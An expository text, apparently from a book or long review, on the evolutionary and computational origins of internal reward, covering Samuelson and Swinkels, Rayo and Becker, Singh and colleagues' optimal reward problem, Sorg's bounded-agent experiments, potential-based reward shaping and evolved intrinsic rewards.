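Reproduction is rare. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, put the chance that a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a successful birth at about 2%. At that rate, a learner rewarded only by births would need 149 encounters to have a 95% chance of being rewarded at least once, whereas meals give feedback several times a day.

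The reward would also come late. A human birth follows conception by nine months, and whether the child will have children of its own remains unknown for many years. Thousands of meals, journeys and quarrels happen in between, and nothing about the birth shows which of them helped. A value function can in principle pass credit back along such a chain, but only after the learner has been through it many times, and no animal lives long enough for that.

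Some facts stay true over many generations. Ripe fruit gave a starling's ancestors energy in almost every habitat they occupied, although the bushes that bore it changed from year to year. Ancestors that liked sweetness left more young, so selection could make this liking innate without any bird working out that sweet food supplies energy. Each bird then only has to learn where to find fruit that year.

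The argument holds only if the world is partly stable. If the best action never changed, selection could reward that action, as it seems to have done with moths that fly towards light. If nothing stayed the same from one generation to the next, no inherited reward would be better than any other.

### Pleasure as a correction to belief

Samuelson and Swinkels credit another economist, Arthur Robson, with the point that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Their own argument concerns an agent that already has beliefs about the consequences of its actions but uses those beliefs badly.

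The agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating a certain food. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. It gets an imperfect clue about each probability and applies the same rule to both clues to form its estimates. Survival is worth 1 to the agent and death 0, and accepting brings an extra pleasure y. It therefore accepts whenever

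y + (estimated p − estimated q) > 0

The best value of y makes the agent indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. An agent that reads its clues correctly is already indifferent then, so its best y is zero. A being with full causal understanding would therefore do best by valuing only descendants, because any separate pleasure in eating would make its choices worse.

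One of their numerical examples shows both halves of the result. Suppose that a bird's chance of survival if it eats a berry is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the bird can judge it perfectly. If it leaves the berry, the chance is always one third, but the bird's clue about this is pure noise, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bird takes both clues at face value. The formula gives a best y of one third, and the survival rates follow from the same assumptions:

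| What the bird knows | Pleasure in eating | How often it eats | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chance if it eats | 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| Only the chance if it eats | 1/3 | 78% | 52.5% |
| Both chances | 0 | 67% | 55.6% |
| Both chances | 1/3 | 100% | 50.0% |

The pleasure that helps the ignorant bird makes the knowledgeable one eat every berry, including those that are likely to kill it.

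A pleasure of this kind corrects the agent's mistakes about the food rather than measuring how good the food is. Only mistakes made when the agent is nearly undecided matter, since a small pleasure cannot change any other choice. Suppose the true benefit of eating averages 0.1 plus half the bird's estimate. When the bird estimates 0.6, the true benefit averages 0.4, so if most of its estimates are that high, it usually overrates food. But when it estimates −0.2, the true benefit averages zero, so it should eat whenever its estimate is higher than that. The best y is therefore 0.2, which makes a bird that usually overrates food eat more.

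If the estimate is a poorer guide, so that the true benefit is 0.1 plus only a tenth of the estimate, the best y rises to 1 and the bird eats regardless of what it believes. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't choose to stop blinking for more than a few seconds. Our reasons for not blinking are rarely good enough for selection to have favored the ability to act on them.

Selection could instead have given animals better beliefs, so the argument depends on beliefs being harder to improve than preferences. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a small mutation can make an agent like carrots a little more, and selection will keep the change if it helps, however complicated the link between carrots and healthy young. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects would take far more trial and error. They admit that a single rule for interpreting every clue is unrealistic,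 but say that any feasible set of rules would be coarse compared with the range of situations an animal meets.

The same reasoning suggests that a reward may depend on things that have no effect on the payoff. A hunter's belief that today's hunt is dangerous is probably sound, because he can observe the conditions. His belief that food will stay plentiful is less reliable, since famine can follow many good years. He should therefore act on his doubts about hunting but largely ignore his doubts about whether to eat meat already in front of him. Selection could produce this behavior by making uneaten food unpleasant to look at, which fits the common experience that cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

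All this shows only what could happen. To predict a particular appetite, someone would have to measure the errors an animal makes when it hesitates.

### A reward scale with limited range

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, consider how an internal reward should vary with success. They assume that the brain can only produce reward between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that the agent cannot tell two options apart if their expected rewards are too close.

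Suppose that reward runs from 0 to 1 and the agent misses differences smaller than 0.1. One grove yields 60 units of fruit a day on average and another 65, each with a standard deviation of 5. If no grove can yield more than 100 units, a reward of 0.01 per unit fits the scale, but the two groves then average 0.60 and 0.65, and the agent cannot tell which is better. If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for any day above 62.5 units and 0 for any other day, the averages are 0.31 and 0.69, a large enough difference for it to detect.

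In a poor year, when the groves yield 20 and 25, that threshold would give a reward of 0 at both groves almost every day, so it has to fall to 22.5. Rayo and Becker prove that the best reward function in their model is always a single step of this kind, and they compare its movement to a pupil widening in the dark. The step should sit at the result the agent has reason to expect, so it rises after success, which is habituation. It also rises when neighbours do well, because their harvest is evidence of what was possible that day.

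Both limits are necessary. If the agent could detect even the smallest difference, every reward that rose with the harvest would produce the same choices. If the reward had no maximum, selection could make it steeper until the agent could easily detect all the differences.

When the threshold moves, a good harvest today raises tomorrow's threshold, so an agent that foresaw this might hold back. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, propose that selection eased this problem by separating the reward an agent expects when it chooses from the reward it later feels. This would explain why people routinely overestimate how much they will enjoy what they choose.

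The step would also make an animal gamble whenever it expected to fall short, as in the energy budget rule, even if falling short did it no serious harm. Rayo and Becker's model leaves out this drawback because all its options are equally variable. Their result is therefore a good reason to expect relative rewards, but a weaker reason to expect a sharp step.

### Simulated creatures that inherit how to learn

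Economists in this tradition generally assume that selection is complete and calculate the result. Computer scientists have instead simulated selection. Ackley and Littman (1991) combined learning and evolution in an artificial world, where creatures inherited a way of evaluating their situation and used it to learn how to act. Selection therefore shaped the signal they learned from. One population flourished for a long time and then died out. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, note that what evolved in this world was closer to learned reward than to primary reward, and that the work lacked a general theory.

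In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002), Niv, Joel and colleagues evolved the learning rule itself. Each simulated bumblebee foraged for nectar using a small neural network, and selection acted on the rules by which experience changed the network's connections. The evolved bees adapted rapidly when the flowers' rewards changed. They were also risk-averse, preferring flowers with a steady amount of nectar to variable ones, even when they had evolved in a world without variable flowers.

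A simpler bee shows how learning can produce risk aversion by itself. Suppose that one kind of flower always holds half a drop of nectar, and another holds either a full drop or nothing, with equal odds. The bee remembers only its latest visit to each kind. On nine visits in ten it goes to the kind it remembers as better, and on the tenth it tries the other. After finding a full drop, it soon returns to the variable flowers and may find one empty. It then stays away for a long time, because it can't update its memory of the empty flower until it tries that kind again. As a result, it chooses the variable flowers on only 18% of visits, although both kinds give the same average.

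This bee gets no reward for safety and gains nothing by it. The same was true of the bees in Niv's riskless world, where selection could not have favoured caution about variable flowers as such. So an animal's preference can be a by-product of how it learns, even when it seems to reflect what the animal finds rewarding. This makes it harder to infer internal rewards from behaviour, and it provides another alternative to the energy budget rule as an explanation of risk aversion.

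### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto changed only the reward and kept the learner fixed. They began with an agent A, which has a particular learning method and particular senses, a set of environments in which it might live, and a fitness function F that scores a whole life. In each environment, the agent learns from whatever reward function r it has been born with, and its life produces a history. The optimal reward problem is to find

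r* = the reward function, among those A can use, with the highest average F(history) over the environments

Bounded optimality similarly evaluates an agent by the results of its whole design, but its search covers every program the machine could run.

One candidate is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent directly for whatever raises its score. The optimal reward is by definition the best candidate, so it cannot do worse than the fitness-based one. Whether another reward does better, and why, depends on the agent and its world.

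The problem contains two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, an agent learns during its life which actions bring reward in its environment. The outer search compares reward functions across many lives. Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to capture whatever is the same in every environment, including the agent's own weaknesses, and the inner search to capture the rest. The two searches are a computational version of evolution in a lineage of starlings and learning in a single bird.

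### Two boxes and 54,000 rewards

Their best-known test uses a 6-by-6 grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Two boxes occupy different corners of the grid, which gives six possible placements. The placement varies between lives but stays the same throughout each life.

A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step, then fully open, and the food is gone once it is fully open, so the agent must eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step, which refills it with food. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and satisfies its hunger for one step.

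The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a value Q for every action in every state. After each step it updates the value of the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state)

Here α is the learning rate, and γ was 0.99. With a small probability, the agent ignored these values and acted at random. Its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and on whether each box was open, half open or closed, but not on where it was. The researchers tried 54,000 such reward functions and averaged each one's fitness over 200 lives. That is more than ten million lives, not counting the different learning rates they tried. Later researchers looked for faster methods.

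They ran the experiment in two versions. In one, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000. The best rewards they found were these, with the best fitness-based reward beside each:

| Situation | Food throughout: best | Food throughout: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
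|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
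| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

A box is half open only just after the agent has opened it, so the third and fourth rows show the reward for opening boxes. In the version with food throughout, that reward is positive. In the other version it is −0.01, which is negative but still higher than the −0.05 that a hungry agent gets the rest of the time, so the agent learns to open boxes in both versions.

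The advantage is easiest to see when food comes late. For the first 10,000 steps, the fitness-based reward is −0.01 whatever the agent does, so an agent given that reward has nothing to learn from. An agent given the best reward spends those steps finding and opening the boxes, although they are empty. When food appears, this agent begins eating at nearly its full rate, while the other still has to discover that opening a box gives it food.

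The top two rows show a subtler effect. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually takes fewer, so an agent eats more by going back and forth than by waiting beside one box. The best reward function gives a higher reward for eating when both boxes are open, which happens when the agent eats from the second box before the first has closed. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed near one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more often than those with the best one, but they ate less because they did not stop for the food.

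The small penalty for hunger in the table's fitness-based reward also encourages exploration. The agent starts with a value close to zero for every action. When it tries an action and receives the penalty, that action's value drops below those of untried actions, so the agent moves on to something new. A simpler version that gave zero reward for hunger did far worse. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the ideal policy in this task, but it greatly affected how quickly this agent learned.

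The reward for opening boxes is valuable because the agent's life is short. Given unlimited time in an unchanging world, the agent could have learned the best policy from meals alone. In another simulation from the same work, a bird looks for worms in corridors. Its weakness was a faulty model of the world rather than a short life, and the best reward strongly favoured actions it had not tried recently.

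### A difference of degree

Psychologists would call eating extrinsically motivated, while opening empty boxes looks like play. In the simulations, a single search produced rewards for both without distinguishing between the two kinds of motivation. Singh and colleagues take this as support for their view that extrinsic and intrinsic motivation differ only in how directly they serve reproduction. On this view, even sex only predicts reproductive success, though more directly than childhood play does.

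In another experiment on the same grid, one corner always held food and another always held water. Only relief from hunger counted towards fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best one gave an agent 0.04 less reward for being hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. Much larger penalties reduced fitness because the agents drank too often and ate too little. Like opening a box, drinking water added nothing to fitness directly, though most people would class water with food as an extrinsic reward.

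The claim is convincing about where rewards come from, but less convincing about whether they work alike. Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition sharply separates intrinsic rewards from others by requiring a comparison between pieces of information. By that test, the reward for opening boxes is not intrinsic. It depends on the state of the boxes, so an agent that has opened them a thousand times and can predict everything they do gets as much reward as a beginner. A curious monkey would presumably get bored. The corridor bird's reward is closer to being intrinsic, because it depends on the bird's own history.

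Two rewards may therefore be linked equally indirectly to reproduction and still need quite different mechanisms, such as a sensor for sugar and a memory of what the animal has already seen. The Boxes experiment shows that selection can favour rewards for manipulation, but it doesn't show that manipulation, curiosity and hunger differ only in degree in every respect that matters to psychologists or designers.

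### What the modeller puts in

The search could reward open boxes only because Singh and colleagues let rewards depend on the state of the boxes, which they say they did to allow for play. A real lineage would first have had to evolve a way to detect the right kind of object, a step the simulation assumes. The simulation also tries every candidate reward, whereas natural selection works through small changes, each of which must at least do no harm. Samuelson and Swinkels's argument is stronger on this point because it requires only slight adjustments to existing tastes.

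The modellers also chose to count meals as a stand-in for reproductive success, and the agent could sense each meal as soon as it ate. Nothing in the Boxes world is as rare or as delayed as a surviving grandchild. The experiment is therefore good evidence that short lives favour intermediate rewards, but it hardly tests the argument from the rarity of offspring.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, question whether what animals pursue can be described as the maximum of a single number. An animal has many needs at once, and on their account evolution does not maximise anything. It keeps whatever meets a minimal criterion, survival to reproductive age, and many different designs can meet it. They have a point about this variety, which a search for one best reward hides. But meeting that criterion is not enough where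 animals compete. A starling that reaches breeding age and raises one chick passes on fewer copies of its genes than a neighbour that raises four, so something closer to a maximum still matters.

Whether a single number can express a goal is a question with an exact answer. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list five conditions on an agent's preferences, or its designer's, which together are necessary and sufficient for a reward that depends only on the latest experience. Four are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty:

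- The preferences must rank any two prospects, though they may rank them equal.
- They must not run in circles.
- Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into both prospects must not reverse their order.
- For any three outcomes in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one.

The fifth condition, which concerns time, is that putting the same experience before two possible futures must multiply the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that experience. This factor, called the discount, may vary from one experience to another. Some aims, including certain kinds of risk aversion, fail the third condition, so no reward of this kind can represent them.

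These conditions do not affect the main result of the Boxes experiment. The agent was scored on the number of meals it ate, which a single number expresses perfectly, yet it scored higher when it learned from a different reward. So a reward can match the payoff exactly and still be a poor signal for a limited agent to learn from.

Hamidi and Deacon also question the clear division between the two searches. They draw on theories in which patterns of activity within one brain multiply, vary and compete, and suggest that an animal might select among reward functions during its own life. If so, the outer search would not happen only across generations. They call these mechanisms hypothetical, and there is little neural evidence for them.

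Their most basic objection is that evolution cannot explain what makes something an agent, since selection needs living things to act on. They would look for the answer in how an organism uses energy and materials to hold off its own decay, which they regard as a necessary but incomplete foundation for a theory of agency. The agents in the Boxes experiment do not have to hold off decay, and one that finds no food lives exactly as long as one that eats hundreds of meals.

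## How an internal reward offsets an agent's limits

The agents in the Boxes experiment ate more when their reward was not simply a count of meals, largely because their lives were too short to learn from meals alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, generalised this finding to the design of agents. A designer chooses a payoff by which to judge the agent and an internal reward to build into it. Most researchers use the payoff as the reward too, which does no harm if the agent can maximise whatever reward it gets. But if the agent plans only a few steps ahead or has an inaccurate model of its world, a different reward may bring the designer a higher payoff, and which reward works best depends on the agent's particular limit.

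Sorg (2011) concedes in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that an internal reward would not obviously offset an agent's limits, since an agent bad at maximising one reward will generally be bad at maximising others. He and his colleagues tested the claim in tiny simulated worlds, the main one with nine squares. These founding experiments show that the effect exists, but give little idea of how large it would be in a realistic task.

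### Six kinds of agent

Apart from the reward, a designer has to settle how the agent learns, how far ahead it plans and what it remembers. Sorg and colleagues call these the agent's parameters. Combining two ways of choosing the reward with three ways of choosing the parameters gives six agents:

| | Parameters the designer happens to prefer | Best parameters the hardware allows | Best parameters with no limits |
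|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reward equals the payoff | A | B | C |
| Best available internal reward | D | E | F |

"Best" here means having the highest payoff. Moving right or down in the table can never lower the payoff, because each move adds to the designer's options and removes none. The difference between B and C is the performance gap, the payoff lost to the hardware's limits when the designer uses the payoff as the reward. The central claim is that E often does better than B, so a well-chosen reward closes part of the gap without better hardware.

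Sorg and colleagues also conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a different reward. In the paper, this appears as a claim that E and F perform equally, which would mean that the right reward could make up for any limit. But their reason, that unlimited agents can already maximise the payoff directly, fits C and F instead. In his thesis, Sorg uses a simpler table, with only the four agents in the last two columns, and writes that the two unlimited agents do not differ. This version is true almost by definition, because the unlimited parameters include every possible way of behaving, and C therefore already behaves as well as possible.

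The table does not rank B against D. A designer could improve an ordinary agent's parameters or its reward, and the definitions do not imply that either works better. The experiments do not settle this in general. They mostly compare A with an approximation to D, because finding the best parameters for B or E would have taken too much computation.

### A bird that cannot see the worm

The main test world is a three-by-three grid. Walls separate the rows, so each is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and the bird can change corridors only in the left-hand column. One worm lies at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at one of the other two ends, chosen at random. The payoff is the number of worms eaten.

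In the harder version, the bird can tell where it is, whether it is hungry and whether it is standing on the worm, but it can't see the worm from anywhere else. It learns a model of the world by counting. If an action in a given situation has led to some result 3 times out of 10, the bird gives that result a probability of 30%. It then uses the model to work out the best plan, looking as far ahead as necessary. This method is flawed because the bird treats its present observation as a full description of the world. Where the worm can be also depends on which corridor ends the bird has checked since its last meal, and the model doesn't include that history.

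The researchers let the internal reward depend on eating and on how recently the bird had done the same thing in the same place. The best reward they found was

reward = 0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action from that square. Repeating an action from one step ago earns nothing for recency, while repeating one from 20 steps ago earns 0.94. The researchers scaled each pair of weights so that their squares added up to 1. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number would not change the bird's plans.

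Singh and colleagues counted the worms eaten in lives of 10,000 steps, and Sorg and colleagues measured the rate over 200,000 steps. Each figure is an average of 200 runs:

| Agent | Worms in 10,000 steps | Worms per step over 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | 1.1 | 0.0000086 |
| Moves at random | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
| Tracks where the worm may be | not tested | 0.1153 |

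The bird whose reward was the payoff did far worse than one that moved at random. It ate fewer than two worms over 200,000 steps.

The bird gets stuck because of its first success. Until it has eaten, it knows of no food anywhere, so every action looks equally good and it wanders until it finds a worm. From then on, its model predicts that stepping into that corridor end may lead to a worm, although the chance is zero until the bird has eaten somewhere else. If it found a worm on its first visit and nothing on the next 99, it estimates the chance at 1%. It has never found food at the other ends, so 1% is the best prospect it knows of, and it goes back. The estimate shrinks with each visit but never reaches zero. The bird also sees no benefit in actions it has never tried, because its model initially predicts that an untried action changes nothing.

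The recency reward does not correct this false belief, but it gives the bird a stronger reason to go elsewhere. Each time the bird returns and finds nothing, repeating the same actions becomes less rewarding and visiting the other corridors becomes more rewarding, so the bird ends up searching the corridors systematically. Sorg explains that the weight on recency is large because the reward has to outweigh the mistaken prediction of food nearby as well as encourage exploration. The small weight on eating is still necessary, because without it the bird would seldom eat a worm it was standing on. Curiosity usually fades as an agent learns, but the best reward here keeps the bird exploring for life because the worm keeps moving.

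The best reward still left room for improvement. The bird that had it needed about 13 steps per worm, while a bird that remembers which corridor ends it has checked needs 8.67 on average, counting the step spent eating. That average follows from the layout, where neighbouring ends are five moves apart and the outer two are six, and it matches the rate of 0.1153 in the table.

The bird with the recency reward does better than the bird rewarded only for eating partly because it has more memory. Calculating the recency reward requires a record of when the agent last took each action in each square, which the other bird couldn't use. The two birds therefore differ in information as well as in their rewards. But the recency reward makes use of the extra memory without complicating planning. The bird still plans over the same few situations as before, while the tracking agent has to plan over every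 combination of checked and unchecked corridors.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Sorg and colleagues used the same grid to test different limits on how far ahead the bird could plan, from 0 to 9 steps. This time the bird could see the worm, and its model was sound. At each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best combination of the eating and recency rewards.

With a depth of 0, the bird doesn't plan and moves at random whatever its reward. With a depth of 8 or more, the payoff is already the best reward. The farthest worm is six moves away, eating it takes a seventh step, and the reward registers on the eighth, so the bird can always foresee its next meal. At most depths in between, the recency reward helped a great deal. A bird that looks five steps ahead from the wrong corridor foresees no food, so with the payoff as its reward it moves at random and may wander in the dead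 end for some time, whereas the recency reward gets it out.

In some cases, the better reward helped at least as much as two more steps of planning. A planner that examines every sequence of the bird's five actions separately has 25 times as many sequences to examine when it plans two steps further, so a better reward could save a lot of computation where a designer has no shortcut.

Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other limits, with the greatest benefit at some intermediate level, because a very weak agent can't use a good reward and a very capable one doesn't need it. The experiment supports this for one limit in one world. It also means that a designer cannot assume a reward will keep helping as the agent improves, since a bonus chosen for a depth of 4 is at best unnecessary at a depth of 8.

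### Staying away from what the model gets wrong

In the next two worlds, the bird's model was accurate in most places and badly wrong in one. In the Dark Room world, food appeared at the top right or bottom right, and the shortest path between the two spots went through two dark squares in the middle that the bird could not tell apart. In the Windy world, a giant fan in the bottom middle square blew away from the worm, so moves from that square failed 95% of the time. The bird's model could not represent the wind because it assumed that the worm's location did not affect the bird's next position.

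When their reward was the payoff, the birds kept trying the short way. In the Dark Room, the bird kept going in and coming out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. In the Windy world, it tried to push past the fan.

The researchers let the reward depend on eating, on the model's recent errors and on how seldom the bird had tried an action. The best rewards penalised error heavily, which Sorg compares to anxiety. This is the opposite of a curiosity reward, which increases when the agent is surprised. The best rewards also included a small bonus for rarely tried actions, because every model starts out bad and a bird that only avoided errors might never learn a good one.

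Every move in these worlds had at least a 10% chance of going astray. The measure averages errors before squaring them so that ordinary bad luck does not count as error. If the bird correctly expects a 10% chance of slipping, its error is 0.9 when it slips and −0.1 when it doesn't. Over many moves, these average 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. If the bird expects the wrong probability, the average is not zero.

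Sorg and colleagues then tried each world's best reward in the other, along with a version that had rounded weights:

| Reward | Weights on eating, model error and rarely tried actions | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 1, 0, 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found for Dark Room | 0.267, −0.963, 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found for Windy | 0.219, −0.975, 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
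| Rounded | 0.25, −1, 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Ideal agent that avoids the trouble spot | none | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

All three designed rewards nearly matched the ideal agent in both worlds. That benchmark is lower than it could be, because the ideal agent also takes the long way around the dark room. Sorg notes that a truly unlimited agent would probably walk through it, but he did not build one.

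The transfer suggests that a designer can fit a reward to an agent's weakness once and reuse it in different worlds. Sorg and colleagues call the result a small and preliminary illustration. Both worlds had a single trouble spot that was easy to avoid. If the only route to the food had led through the dark squares, a penalty for model error might have kept the bird from reaching it.

### Too little time to learn

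Learning time is also a limit, and Sorg's thesis describes a case in which it reverses the designer's preferences. An agent can eat worms, each worth 0.04 to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Fishing is harder to learn, partly because the agent acts at random one step in ten and may eat the worm on the way, and learning it takes about 12,000 steps.

For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward favoured eating worms and heavily penalised eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish in that time but would have had too few steps left to benefit, so the penalty stopped it from trying. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms. Agents whose reward ranked the foods as the designer did not switch to fishing until lives lasted about 40,000 steps.

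Sorg, Singh and Lewis had invented the worm and fish worlds themselves, so they added a standard task called Acrobot. It is a simulated double pendulum that hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply force only at the joint between the two arms. The agent has to swing the tip up to one arm's length above the fixed joint. Its score was the total number of steps it took to do this 50 times, with fewer steps being better. The agent used Q-learning and stored its values in a table that divided each angle and speed into bins.

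The usual reward is −1 for every step. The best reward found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1, on a scale where the goal is at 0.5. It helped at every table resolution except the coarsest, where the agent could not represent height well enough to use it. At many resolutions, changing the reward helped more than switching to a better resolution would have. This is the only experiment that compares the two changes.

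The Acrobot reward is safe only because the agent is unskilled. Reaching the goal ends both the attempt and the reward. An agent that could hold the tip at a height of 0.4 would earn 0.3 at every step for as long as it avoided finishing.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Researchers had met a similar problem in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for heading the right way but no penalty for heading the wrong way, so it rode in circles. Adding bonuses to speed up learning is called reward shaping. A solution to the problem appeared in 1999, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) still describes it as a breakthrough.

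That solution came from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. Each time the agent moves from one state to another, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole life that starts in state s₀ and passes through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

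[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains, and it depends on where the agent starts, not on what it does. The bonuses shift every policy's return by the same amount, so the policy that was best without them is still best. With height as the potential and no discounting, an Acrobot agent would gain 0.3 for raising the tip from 0.1 to 0.4, get nothing for holding it there, and lose 0.3 for letting it fall back. For an agent riding a bicycle in circles, the bonuses over each lap would add up to zero.

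*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any added bonus without this form may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows something more about the world.

The guarantee preserves a policy that a limited agent may never reach, and it harms the bird with the hidden worm. That bird plans far enough ahead but uses a faulty model, and the potentials cancel in that model just as they do in the real world. Whatever potential the designer assigns to the situations the bird can distinguish, the plan that looked best before still looks best, so the bird returns to the same empty corridor. Singh and colleagues conclude that this bird needs a lasting change in behaviour, which shaping cannot produce. The recency reward can produce it because it isn't a difference of potentials and changes which plan looks best.

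Shaping can still help other limited agents. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its initial values. Shaping therefore gives an agent a head start, which is valuable when its life is short, but the effect fades with experience. In the version of the Boxes world where food arrives late, an agent whose initial values favored opening boxes would have to keep opening them through 10,000 steps without food, even as each empty box lowered the value of opening one.

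A bird that sees the worm but looks only a few steps ahead can also benefit. Over a plan of d steps, the same cancellation leaves γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), so the bird judges each plan partly by the potential of the state where it ends. If the potential were the true value of every state, looking one step ahead would be enough, but a designer who knew those values would already know how the bird should behave. Sorg compared the best potential-based rewards with rewards of other forms and found that the potential-based ones did worse for some agents and worlds.

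### Whether to improve the reward or the agent

One objection is that searching for a good reward uses computation that the designer could have spent on the agent instead. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) addressed this objection in *Strong Mitigation* and distinguished two ways in which a reward can help. In weak mitigation, an agent does better with some other reward than with the payoff itself, however much work it took to find that reward. All the results above are examples of weak mitigation. In strong mitigation, an agent that spends part of its computing time learning a reward does better than an ordinary agent that spends all of it planning, when both take the same time over each decision.

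The first test used a slightly larger corridor world, with ordinary agents that planned between 3 and 11 steps ahead. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the designer did better with a shallower planner that also learned its reward. With more time, the ordinary agent did better, and it behaved perfectly when it planned 11 steps ahead. The exact threshold depends on the computer, but the conjecture about unlimited agents suggests there should be one.

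The reward learners had one advantage unrelated to computing time. Their rewards could include the distance to the worm, a hint about the task that the researchers did not give the ordinary agents. In a larger world, Bratman and colleagues replaced this hint with a measure of model error, and the reward learners still did better when decisions had to take less than about 8 milliseconds. When the agents also had to learn the model of the world, the reward learners did better at every setting tested, partly because their rewards made them explore.

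The method did not always work. In a simulated taxi task, one system learned which reward to give its planner in each situation, in effect setting it subgoals. This worked well when the planner had a correct model but poorly when it was still learning one. Bratman and colleagues suspect that the planner's changing behaviour misled the part of the system that chose the rewards.

Their largest test was the board game Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions on a full-sized board. The payoff was one point for each win and half a point for each draw. The learned reward was a weighted count of the pieces, with a separate weight for each square. Learning it nearly doubled the time per move in one configuration, but agents that learned a reward still scored higher than agents that only planned when both took the same time per move. This is much better evidence of practical value than the test with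 a bird on nine squares. However, every agent learned and played against a single fixed opponent, for 30,000 games at a time, so some of the gain may come from rewards that suited that opponent rather than Othello in general.

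## Methods for finding an internal reward

A designer can judge an internal reward only by having an agent learn from it for a whole lifetime and then measuring how well the agent did. Singh and colleagues' exhaustive search took about 108 billion simulated steps in one version of the Boxes world.

Chance increases the computation needed, because two agents with the same reward seldom eat the same number of meals. Suppose the number of meals in a life has a standard deviation of 20. To be fairly sure that one reward is 10 meals better than another, a designer needs about 32 lives with each. If the difference is 1 meal, the designer needs about 3,200 with each. A search therefore slows down as it nears the best reward, because the remaining candidates differ little.

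### Evolving rewards while agents learn

An evolutionary search keeps a population of reward functions and scores each by how well agents that learned from it perform. It discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best. Because it uses only the final scores, it works with any kind of learner.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved rewards for an agent on Singh and colleagues' grid, which had food in one corner and water in another. Each candidate reward was a small program that turned the agent's situation into a number. Its score was again the agent's relief from hunger, averaged over different placements. The evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search, which had considered only a fixed list of values. Adding four irrelevant random inputs hardly slowed the evolutionary search. These were early results on a grid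 small enough to search exhaustively.

Training a new agent from scratch for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) ran learning and evolution at the same time but at different speeds in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which brings no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many ruins the orchard. Each agent's total reward was its own game reward plus the output of a small neural network, whose inputs were the recent game rewards of all five players.

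The agents updated their policies during every game, while the reward networks stayed fixed. After four million steps, evolution began copying the more successful reward networks with small changes to their weights. Agents kept their trained policies, so they did not have to start from scratch with a new reward network.

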